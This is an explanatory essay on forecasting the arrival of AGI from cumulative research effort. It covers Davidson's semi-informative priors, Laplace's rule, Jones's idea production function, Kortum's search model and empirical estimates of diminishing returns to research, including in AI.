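# Doublings of cumulative research effort as equal chances of reaching AGI

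## Treating AI research as a series of attempts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The definition covers both a single program that does everything and a collection of narrower systems that do it together. AGI has been a central aim of AI research since the field began, by the usual account at a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. To predict when it will arrive, some forecasters estimate how much computing power it would take and when somebody could afford that much. Others survey experts or judge how far present systems still have to go. Another approach uses only the number of years of work researchers have put in without success to estimate how likely the next stretch of work is to succeed.

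Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), the source of the definition above, gives a detailed version of this approach. Davidson wrote it at the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He models the history of AI as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. Each trial is one unit of research input and has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

The model needs a unit for counting trials. The simplest is a calendar year. Another is the researcher-year, one year of work by one researcher. Cumulative effort, written R, is the total number of researcher-years done to date. A hundred people working for ten years bring R to 1,000 researcher-years. They would need ten more years to double it, while a thousand people could double it in one. For research labour, Davidson prefers to define a trial as a fixed percentage increase in R, so every doubling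 of R contains the same number of trials. Much of the disagreement about the forecast is over whether this is the right way to count them.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematics starts with an old puzzle. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident an observer should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if the observer knows only that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed chance p of success. Since the observer has no idea what p is, Laplace spread belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1 and let each day's outcome shift it. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds comes out as

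(s + 1) / (n + 2).

It is as if the observer had watched two imaginary trials before the real ones began, one a success and the other a failure.

No attempt at AGI has succeeded so far, so the rule reduces to 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Such a run is very unlikely when p is large, so each failure shifts belief towards smaller values of p, and the average of p after n failures is 1/(n + 2).

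If each calendar year counts as one trial, starting from the end of 1956, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/66. If 2021 is also a failure, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. This leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

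Davidson thinks this estimate is too high. With no failures yet, the rule would have given the people at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. People could have known even then that very ambitious research projects don't succeed that quickly. Laplace's calculation leaves out the ordinary knowledge that hard projects take a long time. The estimate is still inflated after 64 failures because it started absurdly high and only those failures have lowered it.

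A second fault matters more for the choice of unit. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however large the trial is, so the chance of AGI in the first ten years depends on how those years are divided into trials, even if nothing about the world changes. The chance is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### The beta prior and its four inputs

Davidson's repair keeps the constant, unknown chance p and replaces the even spread of belief about it. He uses a beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 that includes Laplace's even spread as one member. Two numbers fix the curve, and one can read them as counts of imaginary trials: v virtual successes, and some number of virtual failures. Laplace has one of each. The share of successes among these virtual trials is the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first real trial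 succeeds. Call it 1/N. After n real failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v).

The formula comes from counting trials. If v successes make up 1/N of the virtual trials, there are vN virtual trials. The n failures raise the total to vN + n without changing the number of successes, so the share of successes becomes v/(vN + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v gives the expression above.

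Suppose the first year of research has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching AGI, so N = 100, and set v = 1. After 50 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/150. After 100 failed years, it is 1/200, half the initial chance.

The fewer the virtual successes, the faster failures lower the estimate. In the same example, 50 failures would bring the chance down to 1/600 with v = 0.1, but only to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson thinks the estimate falls too far with v = 0.1, since fifty years without success is not very surprising at odds of 1 in 100 a year. He thinks it falls too little with v = 10, since a century of failure had only about a 37% chance of happening at those odds, yet would lower the estimate only to 1/110. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) uses the same contrast to explain the parameter. Davidson settles on values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly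 uses 1, partly for convenience, because with v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/N, there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Others might judge differently what a sensible update looks like, but the choice makes little difference when the trials are calendar years. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

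The first-trial probability matters much more, and it is the least well-supported part of the calculation. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The one he trusts most is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven successes of that general kind, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allows for the failures that this list leaves out. He also considers how rarely technology has transformed work and society, how many such breakthroughs one could plausibly predict at once, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open (an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year). When each trial is a calendar year, his estimates range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first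 century of effort. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The two remaining inputs are the start date, before which failures don't count (usually 1956), and the trial definition.

With a starting chance of 1/300, v = 1 and 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Without the earlier failures, the chance over the same sixteen years would be about 5%. The 64 failures therefore lower the forecast only slightly, and it is low almost entirely because the starting chance is low. Davidson likewise concludes that someone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% can't justify it just by pointing out that researchers have been trying since the 1950s. They must either have thought AGI extremely hard to begin with or be relying on another kind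 of evidence.

### Three units and three forecasts

Davidson runs the calculation with three definitions of a trial. One is the calendar year. Another is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years done so far. The last is a 1% increase in compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into developing an AI system; he counts the largest amount that anyone has yet used on a single system. The forecasts for AGI by 2036, as he gave them in 2021, were these:

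| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Percentage increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Percentage increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central figure nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, mostly because the lower rows assume more trials per year. Davidson used the number of published papers to estimate that the AI workforce was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI gets through more trials in a year than a typical field. Compute was growing even faster, because its price was falling and developers were spending more on their largest systems.

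The change of unit explains only part of the 15%, however. Half the weight in that figure goes to models in which the count starts late, once developers had enough compute to run something like a human brain, which leaves few failures to update on. With no weight on a late start, Davidson's central figure for compute is about 12%.

He estimated an overall 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He gave each of the three units an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he chose these starting weights by intuition. He then shifted weight away from the models that had given AGI by 2020 the highest probability.

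### Why 1% steps and doublings are the same claim

Davidson defines a trial for research labour as a 1% increase in R, though his calculations use steps of 0.01%. His shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* expresses the same assumption in doublings, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years contains as many trials as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

About seventy successive 1% increases make a doubling, since 1.01⁷⁰ is almost exactly 2. If every 1% increase in effort has the same chance of producing AGI, then all doublings are equally likely to produce it, wherever they start. As the steps shrink towards zero, the chance of AGI from a small increase in effort from R₁ to R₂ becomes proportional to ln(R₂/R₁), the natural logarithm of the ratio. Because only the ratio matters, one can also describe the proposal as counting log effort (ln R) instead of raw effort (R).

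The first-trial probability has to change along with the step, and Laplace's rule went wrong by holding it at 50%. Say the first 1% step has a chance of 1 in 1,000, with one virtual success. The formula then gives the first doubling a chance of about 6.5% and, if that fails, the second about 6.1%. Now count in whole doublings from the outset, with a first-trial probability of 6.5%. The second doubling again comes out at 6.1%. (With v = 1 the agreement is exact. For other values the difference disappears once the steps are small.)

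"Equal chances" means that the model gives every doubling the same true chance of reaching AGI, though nobody knows what that chance is. The estimate of it falls slightly each time a doubling passes without AGI, because a failure is evidence that the true chance is low.

If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in cumulative research effort, growth from 100 to 200 researcher-years contains as many trials as growth from 1,000 to 2,000, whether the step is 1% or a doubling. If each trial is a single researcher-year, the second period contains ten times as many. Adjusting the first-trial probability cannot undo this difference, because switching to researcher-years changes how the trials are distributed over time, not just how finely they are divided. Counting in percentages also requires a starting level of effort above zero, because any increase from zero is infinitely large in percentage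 terms.

### What the forecast leaves out

Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956. They know the general history of science and technology, and once a year they hear how many people are working on AI, how much compute the field is using, and that AGI does not yet exist. They never hear what any AI system can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by some later year.

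This approach leaves out most of what people debate about AGI: the abilities of current systems, how fast they are improving, estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and the forecasts of AI researchers. A few of the compute calculations use estimates of the brain's computing power, which Davidson concedes departs from the spirit of the exercise. He offers the result as a starting point for readers to adjust using all the omitted evidence, and it matters less the more they trust that evidence.

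Davidson acknowledges that this approach makes the near-term chances of AGI too high. In 2021, looking at existing systems might have been enough to rule out AGI for several years, but the person in isolation can't see those systems. Assuming no AGI through 2025 lowers Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. Hardly anyone thinks AGI was as likely to appear in 1957 as in 1997, and if the work has to pass through many stages, the early trials had almost no chance of success. Davidson tested this with models in which several steps must be completed in sequence. When he set both kinds of model to give the same chance of AGI within a century, they agreed to within a factor of two after about fifty years, because the stepwise model includes uncertainty about how many steps remain, including the possibility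 that there is only one.

That is a fair defence of the simple model for somebody in isolation, but a much weaker one for somebody who can see that several hard problems are still open. Using Laplace's generous starting chance of 50%, Davidson calculates that if three problems have each gone unsolved after 64 years of effort, and solving one would tell us nothing about the others, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single problem.

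### The two premises

This arithmetic does not favour percentage steps over other units, because the beta prior works just as well with calendar years or raw researcher-years as with doublings. The case for doublings has to come from claims about how research works, and Davidson's argument depends on two such claims.

The first is that each doubling of cumulative effort raises the field's technology level, a measure of how advanced it is, by the same percentage. Davidson takes this from an economic growth model in which ideas may get harder to find as a field advances. The second is that equal percentage increases in the technology level are equally likely to bring AGI. He says this "is not a trivial claim", since one could as easily assign equal chances to equal absolute increases.

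If both assumptions hold, each doubling of effort raises the technology level by a fixed percentage, and each such rise has a fixed chance of producing AGI. Economists can check the first assumption against records of research spending and output in other fields, but there is no such record for the second because no one has yet built AGI.

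## How diminishing returns link effort to progress

Davidson derives the first premise, that every doubling of effort brings the same percentage gain, from what economists call the idea production function. Davidson's version goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). The equation relates the speed of progress at any moment to the number of researchers and how far the field has already advanced.

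### The idea production function

In symbols,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ.

A group of people solving a crossword together can illustrate the variables. The technology level, A, is the number of answers they have filled in, dA/dt is the speed at which they add answers, say per hour, and L is the number of people in the group. The constant δ (delta) stands for whatever makes this group fast or slow regardless of its size, such as how well its members know the setter's tricks.

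The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Two people solving a crossword together may both work on 7 across, but only one of them can add the answer. At λ = 1 this never happens, and doubling the group doubles its speed. At λ = 0.5 doubling the group makes it only about 41% faster, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. At λ = 0 extra people make no difference.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how the answers already in the grid affect the next one. They supply letters for the clues that cross them, but people solve the easy clues first, so the remaining ones are harder. As the grid fills, the same group speeds up if the letters matter more (φ > 0), slows down if the harder clues matter more (φ < 0), and keeps the same speed if the two effects cancel (φ = 0). Doubling A multiplies the group's speed by 2^φ, so it works 1.41 times as fast at φ = 0.5 and a quarter as fast at φ = −2.

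Unlike a crossword, the equation has no end point, so A can rise forever. φ describes how knowledge affects discovery when the size of the group is fixed. In a real economy, better technology also raises output, which can pay for more research. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, use a similar equation and count this effect separately from the direct effect of knowledge on discovery.

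### Two senses of "harder to find"

People who say that ideas are getting harder to find may mean either of two things, and the argument for doublings needs only the weaker one. Dividing both sides of the equation by A brings out the difference:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(φ − 1).

The left side is now percentage growth, and the exponent of A on the right has dropped from φ to φ − 1. If φ is below 1, this exponent is negative, so with a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows as the field advances. This happens even if φ is positive, meaning that earlier discoveries help.

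If φ = 0.5, a fixed team that adds 10 units a year when A is 100 (10% growth) will add 20 units a year when A reaches 400. Each unit then takes half as much work, but growth has fallen to 5%. To get back to 10%, the field would need twice as many researchers (if λ = 1). With φ = −0.5, the team would add only 5 units a year at A = 400, so both a unit and a percentage point of growth would take more work than they did at A = 100.

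The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors use the phrase in the percentage sense in their 2020 study of research productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) do the same in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, though they write the exponent in the percentage equation as −φ. Their φ equals 1 minus Jones's φ, so a positive value means only that Jones's φ is below 1. Davidson, however, mentions ideas becoming harder to find as a possible reason for Jones's φ to be below 0, and Le Van and colleagues also use the phrase for the negative case. That is a stronger claim, because it implies that each absolute advance takes more research effort than the last, and Davidson's derivation doesn't depend on it.

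Earlier models of research and growth, such as Paul Romer's from 1990, set φ to exactly 1. Percentage growth then depended only on the number of researchers, so doubling that number would permanently double the growth rate. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, so he put φ below 1.

With φ below 1, a constant workforce produces ever smaller percentage gains, so steady growth requires a growing workforce. In the example with φ = 0.5, the workforce has to double each time A quadruples. In general, A doubles λ/(1 − φ) times for each doubling of the workforce. This ratio is called the returns to research, r. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

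### From yearly progress to cumulative effort

So far the equation gives only the speed of progress at one moment. Connecting the technology level with R, all the researcher-years done to date, means adding up that progress over time. Suppose first that λ = 1, so that dA/dt = δLA^φ. Dividing by A^φ collects everything about the technology level on one side:

A^(−φ) dA/dt = δL.

By the ordinary rule for differentiating a power, the left side is the rate at which A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) rises. On the right, L is the rate at which R rises, since a hundred researchers add a hundred researcher-years every year. Two quantities that always rise at the same rate also rise by the same total. Counting from a point at which both A and R were zero gives

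A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δR.

(A field that begins with some knowledge already in hand has an extra constant in this line, which matters most in its early years.) The last step is to multiply by 1 − φ and raise both sides to the power 1/(1 − φ):

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k = [(1 − φ)δ]^m.

Both k and m are positive because φ is below 1, so more effort always means a higher technology level.

Doubling R raises the technology level A from kR^m to k(2R)^m, which is 2^m times as high. This ratio doesn't depend on k or the original size of R, so the tenth doubling raises A by the same percentage as the first. The same is true of smaller percentage increases. At φ = 0.5, m is 2, and each 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%.

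The table follows three fields through three doublings of effort. Each has a technology level of 1 after 100 researcher-years.

| Researcher-years | A at φ = 0.5 (m = 2) | A at φ = 0 (m = 1) | A at φ = −2 (m = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 16 | 4 | 1.59 |
| 800 | 64 | 8 | 2 |

The fields end with very different values of A, but within each column every doubling multiplies A by the same factor, which is smaller when φ is lower. One can therefore accept the first premise without knowing much about φ, as long as it is below 1.

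But φ has to stay constant. If it drifted from 0.5 down to −2 as a field matured, early doublings of research effort would each quadruple the technology level, while much later ones would raise it by only about 26%. According to an article in the magazine The Market for Ideas, research productivity need not change smoothly, or even always in the same direction, as ideas accumulate. A field might stall for decades and then speed up after one discovery. For such a field, A = kR^m would at best describe a long-run average, and assuming equal steps would be a poor way to predict the gain from any particular doubling.

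The derivation also assumes that no knowledge goes out of date. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, some knowledge becomes obsolete in every period, so A depends on when research took place as well as how much there was. If existing knowledge makes discovery difficult enough, the technology level can swing up and down. A high stock of knowledge slows research until new ideas no longer replace the obsolete ones. The stock then falls, and discovery becomes easier again. They present the parameter values behind their most complex cases as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows how the equation could fail but isn't evidence that any field behaves this way.

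### At and above φ = 1

Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the technology level A by the same percentage only if φ is below 1. When φ is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate of A is δL, so every researcher-year raises A by the same percentage, however many came before it. If that percentage is 0.1, going from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises A by about 10.5%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by about 172%. If equal percentage steps in A are what matters, the natural unit of effort in this case is the researcher-year.

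For any φ below 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies A by the same factor, although that factor grows very large as φ approaches 1. At φ = 0.9, m is 10 and each doubling multiplies A by 1,024.

When φ is above 1, advances make further progress so much easier that A becomes infinite after a finite amount of research. Suppose φ = 2, A starts at 1, and δ is 0.001. The first doubling of A takes 500 researcher-years, the second 250, and the third 125. Each doubling takes half as much work as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 1,000 researcher-years. No real technology can do this, so although a field might behave as if φ were above 1 for a while, the equation would eventually have to stop applying.

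### Duplicated work and sudden growth

In A = kR^m, progress depends only on the total amount of research, so a hundred people working for ten years produce as much progress as a thousand people working for one year. Davidson acknowledges that his definition of a trial leaves out any benefit from spreading research over time.

A λ below 1 restores some of that benefit. Replacing L with L^λ in the derivation gives A = kQ^m, where Q is the sum of L^λ over time. At λ = 0.5, a hundred people add 10 to Q each year, the square root of 100, or 100 over ten years. A thousand people working for one year add only about 32. Both groups put in 1,000 researcher-years, but the smaller one adds about three times as much to Q. Each doubling of Q now multiplies A by 2^m, while a doubling of R may multiply it by much less.

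Davidson keeps λ at 1 and says in a note that a lower value "wouldn't change any of the results". He sets the chance of AGI per trial so that a field whose cumulative effort grew by 4.3% a year, the American average, would get the same forecast as in his calendar-year model. He then works out how many more trials AI research completes at its own, faster growth rate. He argues that a lower λ slows AI and the average field in the same way, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

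This is right for steady growth. If the AI workforce has long been growing at 11% a year, Q grows at about half that rate when λ = 0.5. In the average field, Q grows at about half of 4.3%, so AI research still gets through trials about two and a half times as fast as the average field. Halving the growth rate halves the number of trials in any period, but the same calibration doubles each trial's initial chance of success, so the forecast is unchanged.

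The argument fails when the workforce jumps. Suppose the workforce has grown steadily at 10% a year, so that R equals ten years of work at the current staffing level. At λ = 0.5, Q grows at 5% a year and equals twenty times its current annual increase. If the workforce then rises tenfold overnight and stays there, R doubles within a year. Q gains only about 3.2 times its old annual increase (the square root of ten), which raises it by 16%, or roughly a fifth of a doubling. Under steady growth, Q doubles once for every two doublings of R, so in Davidson's calibration one doubling of Q has the same chance of reaching AGI as two doublings of R. The year therefore counts as about 0.42 of a doubling of R, less than half of the full doubling that counting R directly would give.

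Ignoring λ causes a smaller error when workforce growth changes more gently. Davidson uses the example of a workforce that grows at 11% a year until 2020 and at 16% afterwards to show that R is slow to catch up when the workforce accelerates, because the new researchers at first add little to the work already done. Between 2020 and 2036, R would double about 3.2 times. Allowing for λ = 0.5 reduces this to the equivalent of about 3.0 doublings, an error of only 8%.

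The error changes sign if the workforce stops growing. Suppose it grows steadily by 10% a year and then stays constant for ten years. R doubles over those ten years. At λ = 0.5, Q rises by half, as much as it would from about 1.17 doublings of R under steady growth, so ignoring duplication makes the forecast slightly too low. Davidson's shortcut is therefore safe for a field that grows smoothly, but it could be badly wrong if AI systems suddenly multiply the number of researchers.

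### Research as a search for the best idea

Jones's equation allows for diminishing returns but doesn't include their source. Kortum (1997) offers an explanation for them in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. He wanted to understand why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) explains the mechanism using an earlier version of the model. Every researcher has ideas at the same average rate. Each idea is a way of making some product, and its quality is drawn at random from a fixed pool. An idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing one for that product. Nobody forgets a good technique, so the best one can only improve, and the better it gets, the more ideas it takes to beat it.

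Each doubling of cumulative research effort, R, yields about the same expected number of breakthroughs, meaning draws that beat all earlier ones. Suppose researchers have made n draws for a product. The next draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all n + 1, so its chance of setting a new record is 1/(n + 1). Going from 100 draws to 200 brings 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/200 new records on average, or about 0.69. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 also brings about 0.69. Draws accumulate in proportion to researcher-years, so doubling R doubles the number of draws. The result holds for any continuous distribution of idea quality.

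The size of the breakthroughs, however, depends on how quickly ideas become rarer as quality rises. Kortum's model requires idea quality to follow a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail. Each time the required quality doubles, the share of ideas that meet it falls by the same factor. If that factor is four and 1 idea in 100 reaches quality 10, then 1 in 400 reaches 20 and 1 in 1,600 reaches 40. The best idea so far will therefore be around 10 after 100 draws, 20 after 400 and 40 after 1,600.

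More generally, if the share of ideas above quality q falls in proportion to q^(−θ), the best of n draws grows in proportion to n^(1/θ). This is A = kR^m again, with m = 1/θ. In the example, θ (theta) is 2, so φ is −1. Because θ is always positive, φ is below 1 without any further assumption.

With a thinner tail, each doubling of draws improves the best idea by a smaller percentage than the last. Suppose the share of ideas above a given quality halves each time that quality rises by one unit. The best idea is then around 10 after a thousand draws and 11 after two thousand, a gain of 10%. After a million draws it is around 20, and after two million it is 21, a gain of 5%. Each doubling still adds the same absolute amount, but the first premise is about percentages, so it is false for this pool of ideas.

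Kortum did not observe the tail of the distribution directly. He assumed that improvements would keep arriving at a steady percentage rate, as they had in the data, and proved that only the Pareto family would produce this. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, also credits him with showing that Pareto distributions are necessary for steady growth in models of this type. The search model therefore explains how equal percentage steps could occur, but it adds little to the evidence that they do, because Kortum assumed steady growth.

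If researchers can combine ideas, progress might come in equal steps even without power-law tails. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones introduces his 2023 article *Recipes and Economic Growth* by observing that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones, which most models ignore. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and each additional ingredient doubles that number. If researchers could try them all, each ingredient would add one unit to the best result even with the thinner tail, and doubling the number of ingredients would double that result. Whether this leads back to doublings of R depends on how much work it takes to find a new ingredient and sort through the combinations.

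For simplicity, Kortum also leaves out any help that one discovery gives to the next, but he suggests that a fuller model could let successful research improve the pool of undiscovered ideas. The choice of unit depends heavily on how much the pool improves. If every breakthrough raised the quality of the whole pool by the same percentage as it raised the best existing technique, finding a better technique would never get harder. A constant workforce would then produce steady percentage growth, which is the case φ = 1, and each researcher-year would count the same.

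## What the evidence says about diminishing returns

Economists can't observe φ directly, so they infer it from measurements of how fast a technology improves and how fast its research workforce grows.

Percentage growth in the technology level equals δL^λ A^(φ − 1). Suppose a technology improves by the same percentage every year while its research workforce keeps growing. The growing workforce pushes this expression up, so something else must be pulling it down. If δ is constant, that can only be A^(φ − 1), and since A is rising, A^(φ − 1) falls only when φ is below 1. For growth to stay steady the two effects have to cancel:

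λg_L = (1 − φ)g_A,

where g_L and g_A are the growth rates of the workforce and the technology level. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives g_A/g_L = λ/(1 − φ), which is the returns to research, r.

Growth data therefore reveal r but not λ and φ separately. An r of 1 could mean that λ = 1 and φ = 0, or that both are 0.5. But if r is positive, φ is below 1 for every value of λ above zero. (At λ = 0, steady growth would mean that φ is exactly 1.)

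### Chips, crops, medicine and the US economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for individual products, industries and firms, and for the United States as a whole. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a budget of $100 million counts as 1,000 researchers if the wage is $100,000.

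The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This implies a fairly high φ, even though it sounds like a severe case of diminishing returns. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times, while an 18-fold increase in the workforce is only about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of the workforce went with about five doublings of density, so r is about 5 and, if λ = 1, φ is about 0.8.

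"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares crop yields per acre with spending on seed research. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research spending grew much faster. For medicine, the paper counts the new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved each year. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while approvals per researcher fell by a factor of five. The drug figures show diminishing returns in the stronger, absolute sense, because they measure the number of new drugs, not the percentage by which each year's approvals enlarged the stock. If λ = 1 and A is the number of drugs discovered so far, φ must be below 0.

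For the US economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) gives estimates for most of these cases under two alternative wage adjustments. One of them adds a percentage point to wage growth each year, in case graduates became less able on average as more people went to college. Converted to φ, with λ = 1, the estimates are:

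| What research improved | φ | Each doubling of R multiplies A by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.8 | about 32 |
| Productivity in the semiconductor industry | 0.7 | about 10 |
| Listed firms (four measures, such as sales) | −0.7 to 0.2 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| US farm productivity (US research only) | −0.6 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Productivity of the US economy | −1.6 to −1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wheat yields | −4.7 to −1.4 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
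| Soybean yields | −4.5 to −1.8 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Corn yields | −5.4 to −2.7 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Cotton is the exception. Its φ is about −0.8 on one measure of research spending but about 2.8 on the other, which shows research productivity rising. The crop data are rough because the appendix interpolates between the years with spending records, and bad weather can cut a year's yield sharply. One crop on one of two measures is not much evidence that φ is above 1, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on the choice of spending data.

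The table also assumes no duplicated work (λ = 1). A lower λ would raise every estimate that is below 1, but none would reach 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses an exponent of 0.4 for research labour, which it describes as consistent with earlier estimates. With λ = 0.4, φ for the US economy would be about 0 instead of −1.5.

The pattern isn't confined to America. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, cites a 2020 follow-up in which Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method abroad. One commenter in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why research should be expected to deliver constant percentage growth. That is a fair question about the phrase "harder to find", but constant percentage growth is the right benchmark for Davidson's argument because its first premise is about percentages.

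### Other explanations for falling research productivity

All of this assumes that research productivity fell because A rose. Some economists have offered other explanations, a few of which would be consistent with φ = 1.

One explanation is that researchers have spread out over more products. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, and a generation later 1,000 researchers work on a hundred. Each product still has ten people improving it. If φ = 1, each will improve at the same rate as before, but national statistics will show ten times as many researchers and no faster growth. Economists call growth models of this kind fully endogenous, because in them research can sustain growth without a growing population. If this explanation is right, economy-wide data can't show that φ is below 1.

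The evidence on single products matters here because a growing number of products can't explain why it takes 18 times as many people to keep doubling the density of chips, or why corn breeders need ever larger budgets for the same percentage gain. However finely one divides chip research into specialities, they all contribute to chip density. The objection has more force against a count of all AI researchers, since many of them work on applications such as medical imaging that may do little for AGI.

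Selection is another possible explanation. As research expands, it may draw in people less suited to it, so a tenfold increase in headcount is less than a tenfold increase in effective effort. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 model by Ekerdt and Wu in which this makes average research productivity fall, but only until research stops taking a growing share of workers.

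If half the measured growth in US research effort were illusory for this reason, 1 − φ would halve from 2.5 to 1.25, and φ would rise from −1.5 to −0.25. For φ to reach 1, selection would have to account for the entire increase in the workforce. In the chip industry, that would mean that the additional researchers, who make up 17 of every 18, contributed nothing. I think selection is much more likely to change the value of φ than to remove diminishing returns.

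Thomas Philippon proposed in 2022 that productivity grows by equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. A productivity index would then go from 100 to 102, 104 and 106, and its percentage growth would slowly decline. If research effort is growing while productivity rises by the same amount each year, φ must be below 0.

But additive growth would undermine the first premise in another way. If R doubles every twenty years while A rises by 2 a year, each doubling of R adds 40 to A. That takes A from 100 to 140, a gain of 40%, and then from 140 to 180, a gain of only 29%. The percentage gain from each doubling keeps shrinking, which no constant φ can produce. Fort and colleagues think their results are indirect evidence against Philippon's account, because firms' patents have become more responsive to research spending.

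Fort and colleagues most directly challenge the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They counted patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues mostly inferred the supply of ideas from productivity or yields. Fort's team linked the patents to census records on every American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, fell among listed firms but rose across all firms. Measures that give more weight to influential patents rose in both groups. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined, especially after 2002.

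These results are evidence about the value of φ, but they don't show that it is 1. If patents measure new ideas, patents per researcher correspond to (dA/dt)/L, which at λ = 1 equals δA^φ. This ratio rises with A whenever φ is above 0, but at φ = 1 it would have to rise in proportion to A, so doubling the stock of ideas would double the number of new ideas per researcher. A rise in patents per dollar is therefore hard to reconcile with φ = −1.5 but fits easily with φ = 0.5.

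Patents are also an imperfect measure, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because many ideas are never patented, and the unpatented ones could be those getting scarcer. Their suggestion that regulation or market structure has weakened growth applies well to sales and national productivity, but less well to transistor density, which competition doesn't directly change.

Another objection is that economists can fit any growth record by choosing a different φ for each industry and period. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because an average over forty years can show that φ was below 1 without showing that it stayed constant.

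### Estimating the returns to AI research

For AI, the usual measure of A is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to train a system to a given level. If the same result takes a third as much compute a year later, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

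Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they take research staff and the compute used for experiments to be roughly tripling as well. Both growth rates are therefore about ln 3, so r is about 1. They use R for the effort going into research at a given moment, including compute, rather than for the cumulative total. Under steady growth the two rise at the same rate, so the difference doesn't affect the ratio.

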